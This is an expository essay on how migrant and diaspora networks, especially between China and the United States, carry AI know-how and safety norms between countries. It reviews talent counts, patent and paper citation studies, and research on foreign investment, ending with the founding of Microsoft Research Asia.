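# How diaspora and migrant networks spread AI know-how and safety norms between countries

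## How technical knowledge travels with people

A diaspora consists of people who live outside the country they or their family came from and who keep ties to it. Their contacts with each other and with people at home form a migrant network, through which information and trust pass. These networks are large in artificial intelligence because many of the field's leading researchers work outside the country where they earned their first degree. The largest group moves from Chinese universities to American graduate schools and employers. Some of these researchers later move back, and are known as returnees, while others stay abroad and keep talking to old classmates.

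Migrants may carry knowledge of how to build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and perhaps ideas about how developers should handle it. It is hard to say how much the spread of this knowledge depends on them, since much of what is known about AI in one country reaches another without anybody moving.

### Written knowledge and know-how

Codified knowledge is written down well enough for a stranger to use, as in a paper, a program or a patent. Tacit knowledge is hard to write down, and people mostly learn it by working beside someone who has it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi coined the term "tacit knowledge", and *Semantic Web and Creative AI* (Simić, Olarte Martinez, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) quotes his remark that "we can know more than we can tell".

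A published architecture, the plan of a neural network's layers and connections, is a clear example of codified knowledge. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a long guide from a company that trains and hosts open models, describes how routinely developers borrow such plans. The Chinese team behind the Qwen models began with the architecture of Llama, from the American company Meta. Kimi K2, also Chinese, began with that of DeepSeek-V3. Designs have also spread from China. Researchers at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing published ResNet, a design for very deep networks whose central idea is now in almost every generative model. 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026) reports a count by the journal *Nature* that ranks it as the most cited study of this century. Developers can adopt a design like this without knowing its creators, and they benefit from earlier users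 having already found its weak points.

One example of tacit knowledge is knowing why a large training run is failing. Hugging Face's engineers were training SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 384 graphics processors (GPUs). After about a trillion tokens (the word fragments a model learns from), nothing in the logs looked wrong, and the loss, which measures the model's prediction error, was still falling. But the model was doing worse than an older 1.7-billion-parameter model had at the same stage. The engineers had already tested their changes to the architecture and the data, so they suspected the training software, particularly the part that splits each layer across several GPUs. They trained a small model with and without the splitting, and the split version did worse. Every GPU had been using the same random seed, so parts of the network that should have started with different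 values started with correlated ones. The fix took a few lines of code, and the team restarted the run from the beginning.

Those lines were easy to type, but few people would have known that a falling loss was not good enough, or where to look next. Earlier in the same project, a noisy loss curve had reminded the team of a shuffling bug from some years before. A new laboratory can acquire that kind of memory only by hiring someone who has it or by making the mistake itself.

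Failures are common when training large language models. *L4* (2025) studied 428 of them and found that 74.1 percent occurred after training itself had begun, when a stoppage wastes the most time and computing power. *OPT* (2022) reports that hardware faults forced Meta's engineers to manually restart a 992-GPU run at least 35 times over two months. When the loss diverged, they lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) and resumed from an earlier saved copy.

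Meta also released the logbook of that run, and Hugging Face's guide is as long as a book, so the line between the two kinds of knowledge moves as people write more down. AI may be moving it further. *The Agentification of Scientific Research* (2026) argues that know-how once passed only through close human contact and that language models can now reproduce it at scale, but the paper is a physicist's argument and includes no measurements. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) demonstrates a method in which models infer experts' unstated knowledge from their decisions and put it into words that help novices. The method needs a record of what the experts did, which a frontier laboratory has strong reasons to keep private. The value of hiring an experienced person has probably fallen for standard training problems, but much less for problems the leading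 companies have only recently solved.

### Routes with migrants and routes without

Migrant networks share knowledge most easily through conversation. A researcher abroad tells a former classmate which published result holds up and which one nobody has managed to repeat. The classmate may then cite the work, so economists use citations in papers and patents to track some of these exchanges. Conferences are good places for such conversations. At NeurIPS 2025, one of the main AI research conferences, ByteDance's recruiters in San Diego spoke English and Chinese, and several other Chinese companies had booths where they hoped to hire returnees, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

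Investment spreads know-how more slowly, but more of it stays in the country. An emigrant who knows the universities, officials and engineers at home makes it less risky for a foreign employer to open a laboratory there. Economists count such a laboratory as foreign direct investment, meaning a company's investment in an operation it controls in another country. Local staff learn by working in the laboratory.

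Migrants who return home bring know-how that they could not have passed on in writing. This know-how spreads further when they found a company, university department or research institute, because they then train junior colleagues who have never left the country.

The same mechanism operates when people change employers within the American industry. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) maps the moves of about 60 prominent people among some 40 organisations and treats those moves as a means of transferring knowledge. For instance, the founders of Thinking Machines Lab included several of the people who had directed the post-training of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. Three of them returned to OpenAI together in January 2026. The map shows only where people went, so Fletcher and Khan use each person's earlier jobs to infer what knowledge they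 took with them. That inference is reasonable for a head of post-training but less reliable for a manager.

Four other routes need no migrants at all:

- **Papers and code.** Anyone who can read a published method can try it. What comes across is the recipe that worked, usually without the failed attempts.
- **Open-weight models.** The developer posts the trained parameters and anyone can download, run and modify them. The user gets the finished ability at once but does not learn how to produce the next model.
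- **Training on a rival's outputs.** A developer sends a model a great many prompts and trains its own model on the answers, a technique known as distillation. This copies behaviour, and it needs only access to the rival's product.
- **Theft.** An intruder or an employee copies weights, code or internal documents. The employee may be a migrant, and may equally be anyone else with a password.

Any claim that migrants spread AI know-how has to show that they added something to these routes. If a laboratory in Beijing or Paris could have downloaded the same knowledge, the returnee on its staff saved it some time at most. The claim is stronger when the knowledge was tacit or unpublished, or when the recipients had it before they could have learned it from public sources.

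### Capability, safety practice and safety norm

"AI know-how" covers at least three things that can spread separately. A capability is something a developer can make a model do, such as write working software. A safety practice is something a developer does to reduce harm from its models, such as testing for dangerous abilities before release. A safety norm is a shared expectation that developers should follow such a practice, whether or not the law requires it.

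There is reason to expect AI capability to spread faster than safety practices and norms, because it is profitable and rivals will copy it from any source they can find. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has its abilities the same afternoon, but not the staff or procedures the original developer used to test it. The written part of a safety practice, such as a set of test questions, is as easy to copy as any other document, but running the tests costs money and delays a release. A norm can't be downloaded, because it exists only where developers care what certain other people think of them.

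A company can also follow a safety practice without holding the corresponding norm, or endorse the norm without following the practice. It may test its models because a regulator or a large customer insists, while its staff think no less of a competitor that skips the tests. Another company may sign a pledge but not test its models. Capability, practice and norms therefore need different kinds of evidence. Benchmark scores are evidence of capability, and published test results are evidence of practice. Evidence of a norm would be some sign that developers expect the behaviour of each other and object when it is missing.

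Anthropic's founding shows how technical knowledge and safety norms can move with the same people. According to Fletcher and Khan, a group of senior staff left OpenAI around the turn of 2021 because they disagreed with its approach to safety. The group included Chris Olah, who studied the inner workings of neural networks, and Jared Kaplan, known for scaling laws, which predict how a model improves with more data, parameters and computing power. The new company built a serious safety research programme, but it also based its scaling strategy on Kaplan's work and so sped up a race that its founders had partly hoped to slow. Fletcher and Khan add that the steady departure of safety-minded researchers concentrated their skills outside OpenAI, where they would have little direct effect on its models. People who move to spread a norm therefore also bring their technical skills, and may weaken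 the norm in the place they leave.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

People who migrate or return differ from people who do not. If companies with returnee founders do better than other companies, a simple comparison cannot separate the effect of what the founders learned abroad from the effect of those differences. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) shows how large this selection problem is. It follows up on 100 Chinese-origin researchers and finds that nearly all of the few who went back became founders, senior figures at technology companies or professors at leading universities. Such people might well have built good laboratories even if they had never left home.

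Patent citations can reflect a shared field rather than personal ties. If engineers in Bangalore often cite Indian-born inventors in California, they may be hearing about the work through friends, or both groups may work on software and would cite each other anyway. Careful citation studies therefore compare each citation with a similar patent from the same field and period, which helps to the extent that the categories are narrow enough.

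A natural experiment gets around more of this. It is an outside event, such as a change in visa quotas, that alters who migrates for reasons unconnected with the outcome under study. Take an invented case. A new quota lets many more chip designers into the United States from some country, and hardly any more biologists. Before the change, engineers in that country cite American chip patents 100 times a year, and biologists there cite American biology patents 100 times. Afterwards the figures are 150 and 120. Biology stands in for what would have happened without the extra migrants, so the estimate of their effect is

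(150 − 100) − (120 − 100) = 30 citations a year.

The subtraction removes fixed differences between the fields and any growth they share. It works only if the two fields were following parallel trends before the event and the event affected citations only through migration. Recent events in AI tend not to meet the second condition, because it is difficult to find a year in which only one thing changed. The United States tightened visa restrictions on Chinese students from 2018 onwards, and then the pandemic closed borders while China's own AI industry boomed.

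### How many people are involved

The best-known count of where AI researchers train and work is the Global AI Talent Tracker, from MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025. It used authors of NeurIPS papers as a sample of roughly the top fifth of AI researchers, and the country of their first degree as a stand-in for origin. MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) found that nearly 60 percent of the 2019 sample worked at American institutions, counting graduate students, and that two-thirds of those researchers had earned their first degree in another country. Of the whole sample, 29 percent had earned their first degree in China, but only about a third of that group were in China in 2019. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) repeated the count for 2022. The share with first degrees from China had risen to 47 percent. Researchers had also become less mobile, with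 42 percent working outside their home country, down 13 percentage points from 2019.

*Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, was published by the Carnegie Endowment in September 2026 and follows up an earlier study with coverage of NeurIPS 2025. By then, more of the researchers it covered worked in China than in the United States.

| Share of NeurIPS authors sampled | 2019 | 2022, as first published | 2022, as restated in 2026 | 2025 |
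|---|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% | 46% | 57% |
| First degree in the United States | 20% | – | – | 13% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% | 46% | 34% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% | 27% | 41% |
| Of those with a Chinese first degree, working in China | 34–37% | – | 57% | 69% |

The two versions of the 2022 figures differ by up to four points, so small changes in this table mean little. The sampling method also changed, from 675 people in 2019 to more than 10,000 of 25,677 authors in 2025, those with full career histories. Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, explains that the researchers supplied these histories themselves on OpenReview, the platform that handles NeurIPS submissions. Authors who fill in their profiles may not be typical. NeurIPS also accepted about four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019,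 which made it less exclusive. The overall direction is still fairly clear. A separate analysis by *The Economist*, cited in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, found that half of the presenting researchers in 2025 had begun their careers in China, compared with 29 percent in 2019.

The Chinese diaspora in AI has kept roughly the same share of a much bigger field. Multiplying the table's rows puts researchers with a Chinese first degree who worked outside China at about 19 percent of the whole sample in 2019, 20 percent in 2022 and 18 percent in 2025. A larger part of each cohort now stays in China, but growth in the cohorts has made up for it. Movement between China and the United States is still lopsided, with 30 Chinese-trained researchers in the United States for every American-trained researcher in China in 2025, down from 46 in 2022.

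The Carnegie Endowment offers two likely reasons why more of them stay in China: plentiful jobs in the country's AI industry and tighter American visa rules. Its figures cannot separate the effects of the two, and doing so would need a natural experiment.

A researcher with a first degree from Tsinghua University probably speaks Chinese and has classmates in Chinese laboratories. Sheehan and Zhuang call such a degree a "rough proxy" for country of origin, and it does not establish citizenship. Studies that infer ethnicity from an inventor's name, or that record birthplace, also use a person's background to estimate likely contact. None of these data are evidence of disloyalty or show that any particular person passed anything on, lawfully or otherwise. Sheehan told Nikkei Asia, in the article that KrASIA republished, that nobody can know what percentage of people engage in economic espionage.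 He estimated that Chinese researchers contribute between a quarter and a third of American AI research, and found it very hard to imagine that losses through theft could match that contribution.

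## Immigrant inventors in the United States and citations from their home countries

Economists have long used patents to measure the knowledge that migrants pass home. In one of the most cited studies, *Ethnic Scientific Communities and International Technology Diffusion* (2008), William Kerr of Harvard Business School asked whether a country's industry gains when more scientists and engineers of the same ethnic origin work in the United States. His data cover manufacturing and stop in the 1990s. But he examined every step from identifying inventors' ethnicity by surname to measuring factory output abroad, and later researchers have tested several of those steps.

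### From surnames to factory output

American patents give an inventor's name and address but not a birthplace, so Kerr estimated ethnicity from names. *U.S. Ethnic Scientists and Entrepreneurs* (Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, 2007), which Kerr wrote for general readers, describes the method. He ran 4.3 million inventor names from patents granted between 1975 and 1999 through a database that companies use to target advertising at ethnic groups. An inventor called Ming or Yu counts as probably Chinese, and one called Agrawal or Banerjee as probably Indian. Several groups share the surname Lee, so Kerr used census records to divide those inventors among them. The database recognised 98 percent of the inventors living in the United States and sorted them into nine ethnicities. As a check, Kerr also ran it on people who had filed from abroad, and it classified 99 percent of those in Japan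 as Japanese.

A patent lists the earlier patents it builds on. Kerr next counted how often foreign inventors cited American inventors, excluding companies' citations of their own patents. He sorted the counts by the ethnicity of both inventors and the technology class of both patents, so he could compare, for example, how often Chinese chip designers abroad cited Chinese and non-Chinese chip designers in America. The published article grew out of his doctoral thesis, *The Role of Immigrant Scientists and Entrepreneurs in International Technology Transfer* (Kerr, 2005), which found that foreign researchers cited American researchers of their own ethnicity 50 percent more often than they cited others, after controlling for detailed technology class.

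Most of that difference arose in the first four or five years after the cited inventor filed for the patent, as one would expect if people were hearing about new work from each other. Until late 2000, the American patent office kept applications secret until it granted the patent, so someone with a friend in the right laboratory could learn of an invention years before it became public. The thesis also quotes a survey in which 82 percent of Chinese and Indian scientists and engineers in Silicon Valley reported exchanging technical information with people in their home countries.

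Citations alone do not raise incomes, so Kerr then studied output. He used data on more than 40 countries and 20 manufacturing industries from 1980 to 1997, and paired each country's industry with the matching research community in the United States. China's computer industry, for instance, was paired with ethnic Chinese computer researchers in the United States. He assumed that the larger this community was, the more closely the industry at home was integrated with American science.

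He reported the result as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a 1 percent change in another. His estimates for output ran from 0.1 to 0.3, so a 10 percent rise in integration goes with a rise of about 1 to 3 percent in output at home. The effect compounds for large changes, so doubling the research community would raise output by roughly 7 to 23 percent (a factor of 2^0.1 to 2^0.3). The relationship was strongest in high-tech industries and among Chinese economies. In the thesis, countries that still had many farm workers gained mostly by moving people into factories, while richer ones such as the Asian "tiger" economies gained more output per worker.

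Cause and effect might run the other way. A country with a booming computer industry trains more engineers, some of whom emigrate, so output at home and the research community in America would grow together even if the emigrants sent no knowledge back. To address this, Kerr used the Immigration Act of 1990 as a natural experiment. The Act revised American quotas, and large numbers of scientists and engineers arrived from countries that the old quotas had held back. Kerr used the change in quotas, instead of the actual size of each community, to predict output at home. In the thesis this gave elasticities of 0.3 to 0.4. He warned that these figures are not directly comparable with his other estimates, though they point in the same direction.

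The timing of the quota change makes its effect hard to isolate, though. India, for example, began opening up its economy in 1991, and its industries might have grown faster in those years whatever happened to American visas. Kerr checked his main estimates against general country trends and against changes in schooling and capital abroad, which removes some of the problem. It is hard to conclude from the study as a whole that migrants made no difference, but the exact size of the elasticity deserves less confidence.

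### Migrants citing each other and people at home citing migrants

Inventors from the same country may share ideas in the United States without those ideas reaching their home country. Breschi, Lissoni and Miguelez therefore measured two effects separately in *Foreign-origin inventors in the US*. They call it a "diaspora effect" when migrants from one country who live in the United States cite each other's patents more than otherwise expected. They call it a "brain gain effect" when inventors living in the home country disproportionately cite the migrants' patents.

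The study covered about 174,000 applications to the European Patent Office from 1990 to 2010 that named at least one US-resident inventor from one of ten countries. For every patent that cited one of these applications, it drew a random control from the patents of the same year and technology classes that did not cite that application. If ethnic ties had no influence, inventors of the same origin as the cited inventor would appear as often among the controls as among the citing patents. Each of the two tests used about a million pairs of patents, half of them real citations and half controls.

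| Country of origin | Migrants in the US cite each other more | Inventors at home cite the migrants more |
|---|---|---|
| China | Yes | Yes |
| Russia | Yes, the largest effect | Yes |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes |
| India | Yes | No |
| Japan | Yes, but weaker | Only within multinational companies |
| Iran | Yes, but unstable | Not tested |
| Germany | Slightly | No |
| France | No | Only within multinational companies |
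| Italy | No | Only within multinational companies |
| Poland | No | Not tested |

The results for China agree with Kerr's, as does the general idea that emigrants can be useful to people at home. But the pattern differs so much between countries that an average across them is a poor guide to any one country. French, Italian and Japanese engineers at home seem to learn of an emigrant's work because both work for the same company. Around 60 percent of the Japanese inventors in the home-country sample worked for the company that owned the cited patent. In China, India and Russia the share was between 1 and 3 percent, so the Chinese and Russian results must come from some other kind of contact. Returnees probably don't explain these results, at least not directly, because inventors citing their own earlier American patents after moving home made up only 0.1 percent of the observations.

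The result for India is the most surprising, given the size and reputation of its diaspora. Indian inventors in the United States tend to cite each other, and Indian inventors in third countries tend to cite them too, but inventors in India show no such preference. Breschi and colleagues suspect that India had too few companies and laboratories able to use what the emigrants knew. Alternatively, the knowledge may have reached India in a form that patents do not record. Kerr's thesis cites an estimate that 30 percent of India's software systems workforce rotated through the United States to pick up the know-how for their jobs. A programmer could return knowing how to run a client's system, for example, without having anything to patent.

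Inside the United States, shared origin had less effect on citations between inventors than living in the same city or having co-inventors in common. It mattered mainly for people more than three steps apart in the network of co-inventors, who lacked close professional ties. Relying on compatriots may also have drawbacks. Freeman and Huang (2015), in *Collaborating With People Like Me*, found that American papers by co-authors of similar ethnicity receive fewer citations and tend to appear in less prominent journals.

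### What India loses when an inventor leaves

Even where emigrants do pass knowledge home, the country might have learned more from them if they had stayed. Agrawal, Kapur and colleagues (2011), in *Brain drain or brain bank?*, built a small model to weigh one against the other. Suppose there are N Indian inventors, of whom D live abroad, and Z foreign inventors. An inventor in India has some small chance f of learning from any given foreigner. The chance is higher by a proportion c if the other person also lives in India, and higher by a proportion d if the other person is an Indian living abroad. The total knowledge reaching inventors in India is then

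K = (N − D) × f × [Z + (N − D − 1)(1 + c) + D(1 + d)].

The first bracket is the number of people still in India who can learn anything. The second is the number of people they might learn from, with extra weight for neighbours and emigrants. When an inventor leaves, one neighbour becomes one emigrant, which raises the second bracket only if d is larger than c. India also has one fewer person to do the learning, so d must be greater than 1 for emigration to raise the total, even if living in the same country gives no advantage. This means an emigrant must be more than twice as good a source as an ordinary foreigner.

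The estimates of c and d use 793 American patents applied for between 1981 and 2000 whose inventors all lived in India, with each citation matched to a control patent from the same technology and year. An ordinary foreign patent in this sample had a 49 percent chance of being a real citation. The chance was 39.5 percentage points higher if one of its inventors lived in India and 6.6 points higher if the inventor belonged to the diaspora. Relative to the 49 percent baseline, these are increases of 81 percent and 14 percent, so on average India lost knowledge when an inventor left. Inventors who later emigrated were also unusually good, and their patents went on to receive about 18 citations each, compared with just over two for the rest.

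Kerr's 50 percent is a difference in the number of citations, whereas the 14 percent figure is a change in the probability that a given pair is a real citation rather than a control. The same estimates imply that 55.6 percent of the diaspora patents were real citations and 44.4 percent were controls. Indian inventors therefore cited the diaspora about 25 percent more than expected from the controls, which is half of Kerr's average for all ethnicities. By the same calculation, they cited people living in India nearly eight times as much as expected.

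Agrawal and colleagues found one large exception. Among Indian patents that received nine or more citations, roughly the top 7 percent, the diaspora premium rose to about 103 percent and the advantage of living in India was no longer distinguishable from zero. Because a small number of patents account for most of the economic value, this could change the conclusion about emigration. But the finding rests on only 59 patents. The base rate (0.492) and the diaspora coefficient (0.508) also add up to exactly 1, which means that every diaspora patent in this group was a real citation and none was a control. A probability can't exceed 1, so the method could not have shown a larger effect. If diaspora patents were as common here as in the full sample, at 4 percent, there were only about 26 of them. The result is still interesting for AI, where a few advances matter much more than the rest, but it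 needs a larger sample.

Computing and communications was another exception to the general pattern. Neither living in the same country nor belonging to the diaspora gave a clear advantage in that field. The researchers suggest that India's information technology industry was already drawing on a global pool of knowledge.

### Scientific papers between China and the United States

AI researchers publish far more than they patent, so studies of scientific papers are more relevant here than studies of patents. Xie and Freeman (2023), in *Creating and Connecting US and China Science*, looked at English-language journal articles from 2018 in 21 fields, including computer science. They classified authors as diaspora if they had American addresses and names that suggested birth in mainland China, and as returnees if they had Chinese addresses and had earlier published from an American one.

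The usual measure of scientific ties between the United States and China is the number of papers with addresses in both countries, which were about 12 percent of each country's output. But diaspora authors appeared on 27 percent of all American papers, and returnees on 38 percent of all Chinese papers. Most of the contact between the two research systems therefore came from people who had moved, and a count of joint papers would miss it. Even among the joint papers, 78.5 percent had at least one diaspora or returnee author, compared with about 51 percent if authors had been drawn at random from each country.

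To see whether this contact affected what people read, Xie and Freeman compared citations from papers with only American addresses. Those with a diaspora author cited purely Chinese papers 26,546 times and papers from the rest of the world 145,823 times, a ratio of 0.18. The ratio was 0.10 for papers without a diaspora author, so diaspora papers cited Chinese work about 1.7 times as often relative to work from the rest of the world. Purely Chinese papers, in turn, showed about twice as strong a preference for American papers with diaspora authors as papers from the rest of the world did. Returnees showed a similar preference for American work.

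These ratios pool all fields, so they are weaker evidence than the patent studies, which matched each citation by technology. Part of the preference may come from shared fields rather than personal ties. The figures show that migrants link the two literatures, but it is still unclear how much of the reading happens because of personal contact.

In *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tracked 8,179 researchers who had moved abroad exactly once and had published for at least five years both before and after moving. They compared each with similar researchers who had stayed put. After moving, people wrote far fewer papers with colleagues in the old country and steadily more with colleagues in the new one. The geographic mix of citations to their work hardly changed. Slightly more came from the country of origin than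 from the destination before the move, and the reverse was true afterwards, but most came from other countries throughout.

When a researcher leaves, colleagues in the home country appear to lose a collaborator but keep reading the researcher's papers much as before, which any subscriber can do. If personal contact drove citation as strongly as it drives co-authorship, the two should have moved together. The sample is a poor match for AI, though, because its most common countries of origin were the United States, Britain and Germany, and the five-year rule excludes anyone who left for graduate school before publishing, as many Chinese AI researchers in America did.

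Wu and colleagues also modelled citations between cities worldwide, allowing for distance and for how much each city published. Other countries cited Chinese papers less than the model predicted, although the gap narrowed between 2000 and 2022. Chinese researchers tended strongly to cite American work, while American researchers showed almost no tendency to cite Chinese work.

Language is one likely reason. Kerr's thesis mentions earlier studies in which countries with a common language cited each other's patents more and gained more from each other's research. Readers' habits are another likely reason. In Asia Times, researchers who had studied economics papers argued that readers, who choose what to cite, are the main source of bias against Chinese-led work. They reasoned that biased editors would hold Chinese authors to a higher standard, so the Chinese-led papers they published would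 be cited more, but these papers are cited less. Reviewers are a less likely source because they often don't know who wrote a paper. This reasoning does not show whether readers are prejudiced or unfamiliar with the work. A reader who has never met anyone from a Chinese department may not think of looking there.

Citation counts will understate what Americans learned from Chinese research if they used its ideas without citing them, and what they could have learned if they never heard of them. Under-citation also makes a colleague who reads Chinese more valuable. Xie and Freeman left out Chinese-language journals, so their figures don't capture what diaspora researchers may learn from those journals and pass on in conversation.

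### Errors in matching names and in counting citations

All the patent studies depend on guessing origins from names, and errors in those guesses can push the results up or down. Kerr's method cannot distinguish engineers who recently immigrated from those whose grandparents did. A young Italian doctoral student at Yale and an Italian-American engineer in New Jersey may share a surname but have no contact. Mixing them makes ethnic ties look weaker than they are, which might explain why Breschi and colleagues found so little for Italy and France. When they repeated the test on a smaller sample using inventors' recorded nationality, the estimates were generally larger, but France, Italy and Poland still showed no effect.

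First names help researchers judge whether an inventor is a migrant. The name database that Breschi and colleagues used links about 80 percent of people called Rajiv to India and 10 percent to Britain, and 99 percent of people with the surname Laroia to India. An inventor called Rajiv Laroia is either an Indian migrant or someone close to the Indian community, whereas a John Laroia might well be neither. Xie and Freeman also used the spelling of names. They counted a Jianguo Xie as born in mainland China, because the name follows the mainland's system for writing Chinese in Roman letters, and left out a John Xie.

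Nationality also misses some members of a diaspora. Breschi and colleagues found many more Iranian inventors by name than by passport, even though Iranian names are very distinctive. They think the difference consists of families who fled the revolution, later became American citizens and still form a community. Agrawal and colleagues preferred a strict list of 6,885 surnames that were almost certainly Indian. In a telephone survey, 97 percent of people with those names confirmed they were of Indian origin. Adding ambiguous names cut the estimated diaspora effect by almost half.

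A different error makes ethnic ties look stronger. Patent offices record the same inventor under several spellings. If an inventor cites their own earlier patent under another spelling, it is counted as one person citing another of the same ethnicity. Companies also file under many names, so a subsidiary citing its parent can look like knowledge passing between friends. Breschi and colleagues point out that Kerr had not merged duplicate inventors, and that earlier studies generally did not explain how they had identified companies. They put a lot of work into both and still found an effect for China, so duplicates cannot explain all of Kerr's result, but his 50 percent is probably somewhat high.

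Citations are a rough measure of learning, because lawyers and patent examiners add many of them, sometimes to inventions the inventor had never heard of. Agrawal and colleagues quote a survey in which inventors looked back at particular citations. About a quarter of the citations reflected a fairly clear transfer of knowledge, another quarter a possible one, and half none. Random noise of this sort averages out over a million pairs, but examiners might have consistent habits that bias the results. Breschi and colleagues therefore checked whether the diaspora effect was stronger in citations that applicants had added themselves. It was stronger for China, India, Japan and Germany, as one would expect if people were learning from each other. For South Korea it was stronger in the examiners' citations, which is hard to explain. They could run this check only within the United States, because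 patent offices elsewhere do not oblige applicants to disclose the earlier work they know of, so the brain gain results have not been confirmed in this way.

### Applying the method to AI

None of these studies separates AI from other fields. Xie and Freeman cite the closest figure, which comes from the 2023 AI Index, a yearly survey of the field. Measured by joint papers, the United States and China were each other's most frequent foreign partner in AI research. This count does not measure what either side learned.

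An AI version of Kerr's study would work better with papers than with patents. It could also avoid guessing researchers' origins from their names, because the OpenReview profiles behind the Carnegie Endowment's talent count already list degrees and employers. Citations would have to be matched within narrow topics, such as the training of image generators, because "machine learning" is too broad. The study would also need a natural experiment, such as a visa rule that affected graduates of some universities but not graduates of similar ones.

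The most useful measure would be timing. The extra citations Kerr found came mostly in the first few years, when contacts in America could know about work that was still secret. AI researchers often post a paper online as soon as they finish it, so for published results the head start from knowing the author may have shrunk to weeks. Researchers could test this by checking whether laboratories in Beijing or Bangalore adopt a new method sooner when a former classmate of their staff helped to invent it. Citations alone would be a poor guide to adoption, because companies such as DeepSeek release code and model designs in which borrowed methods are visible even when uncited. The test would also miss know-how that a frontier company never publishes. To trace that, researchers would have to follow the people who have it from one employer to the next.

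## Emigrants and investment abroad, from Microsoft Research Asia to Mistral

Emigrants may also spread know-how by making foreign companies more likely to invest in their home countries. Economists have fairly good evidence that this happens across industries. The best-known cases in AI are Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing and Facebook's in Paris, but both companies had other reasons to open labs there.

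### Migrants and foreign investment

*Migrant Networks and Foreign Direct Investment*, by Javorcik, Özden and colleagues, compares how much American companies had invested in 56 countries with how many migrants from each country lived in the United States, in both 1990 and 2000. Investment also affects migration, because a new American factory gives people a reason to stay at home but may also transfer some of its staff to America. The researchers therefore used instruments, which are outside factors that predict how many people emigrate, including the price of a passport, the number of migrants 30 years earlier and the presence of an American military base 20 years earlier.

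They found that a 1 percent larger migrant population goes with 0.35 to 0.42 percent more American investment in the home country. For migrants with degrees, the range was 0.41 to 0.52 percent. By the first estimate, doubling the number of migrants would raise investment by about 27 to 34 percent.

An instrument is valid only if it affects investment through migration alone. Burchardi, Chaney and Hassan (2016), in *Migrants, Ancestors, and Investments*, object that a cheap passport also makes it easier to travel between a parent company and its subsidiary. They add that some countries may attract investment and send migrants for reasons the study could not observe. Javorcik and colleagues had a partial answer to the second point. Within a given country, American investment was higher in the industries where more of that country's migrants worked in the United States. That comparison removes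 fixed differences between countries, but it does not use the instruments, so investment could still be driving migration.

Burchardi and colleagues compared American counties instead, and used the timing of arrivals since 1880 as a natural experiment. German immigration peaked late in the nineteenth century, when the Midwest was booming. Italian immigration peaked a few decades later, when the West was attracting more newcomers. Partly because of this timing, the Midwest has many residents of German descent and the West has many of Italian descent.

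To measure this, the researchers combined two figures for each period, a push and a pull. For Germany and a particular US county, the push is the number of people who left Germany for the United States, excluding those who settled in the county's region. The pull is the share of non-European immigrants who settled in that county. Any special attraction between Germany and the county, which might also explain today's investment, therefore has little influence on either figure.

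For an average county, doubling the number of residents with ancestry from a given country raised the chance of any investment link with that country by 4 percentage points. It also raised the number of local jobs at subsidiaries of that country's companies by 7 percent. The apparent effect of ancestry on trade faded when the researchers estimated it from historical arrivals, so simple correlations in this field can mislead.

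The effect on investment was stronger for distant countries and weaker for countries with poor legal institutions. Burchardi and colleagues concluded that ancestry helps mainly by spreading information, and much less by helping companies enforce contracts, though they call this evidence indirect. They also could not rule out that extra investment by one county replaces investment by another.

Each additional resident made less difference as a community grew, presumably because the useful information had already spread. If the same applies to AI, one more Chinese engineer in Silicon Valley would add little to what companies there know about China, but a single well-placed emigrant might still change what one company does with that information.

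*Ethnic Innovation and U.S. Multinational Firm Activity* (Foley and Kerr, 2011) followed 641 American multinationals between 1982 and 2004 and estimated inventors' ethnicity from their names, as Kerr had done in his work on citations. When the share of a company's American inventions by people of one ethnicity rose by one standard deviation, the share of its foreign assets in the matching countries rose by 2.3 percentage points. A company with more patents by such inventors was also 4.2 percentage points more likely to do research in those countries, compared with an average of 48 percent. It was more likely to own its new subsidiaries there outright, perhaps because its own engineers had the local knowledge that other companies get from a partner.

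However, a company that already plans to open an office in Beijing might hire Chinese engineers to help. To address this, Foley and Kerr predicted the ethnic mix of each company's inventors from the cities where the company had first operated and the growth of each ethnic group among other companies' inventors in those cities. An influx of Chinese engineers affects a San Francisco company more than one in Miami, regardless of either company's plans. The predicted mix was still associated with higher sales and employment in the matching countries, while the estimates for assets and pay were positive but less certain. Foley and Kerr admit that a far-sighted manager might have chosen San Francisco with China in mind.

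When a company opens a laboratory abroad, the staff there can learn from colleagues at headquarters without emigrating. Kerr and Kerr (2015) found in *Global Collaborative Patents* that teams with inventors both in the United States and abroad are especially common when an American company begins inventing in a new region. After ten years, these teams still produced at least a third of the company's patents there. By most measures, their patents were better than those of the same company's wholly foreign teams. Joint work may have improved them, or managers may have given mixed teams the more promising projects.

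### Microsoft in Beijing

In November 1998 Microsoft (1998) announced a research laboratory in Beijing, later renamed Microsoft Research Asia, with five employees and a budget of about $80 million over six years. Its first head was Kai-Fu Lee, a Taiwanese-born expert in speech recognition who had studied and worked in the United States. He belonged to the Chinese diaspora in a broad sense, but he was not a mainland emigrant going home.

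Lee probably did not originate the idea. Nathan Myhrvold, who founded Microsoft Research, wrote a plan to expand it in 1997, before Lee joined the company in July 1998. Xconomy's *Expansion of Microsoft Research* (2014) analyses that plan. Xconomy's *Microsoft Research Asia Turns 10* credits Myhrvold and Rick Rashid, the vice president in charge of research, with key roles in establishing the laboratory. According to The Abacus, a newsletter about AI in Asia, Bill Gates then appointed Lee to set it up.

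Rashid's stated reasons were about the market. China had the world's largest population, its computer use was growing fast, and software needed adapting to Chinese users. Talent was the other attraction. In a feature published a day after the announcement, Microsoft (1998) counted more than 3,500 leading computer scientists and doctoral students at Beijing's top universities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

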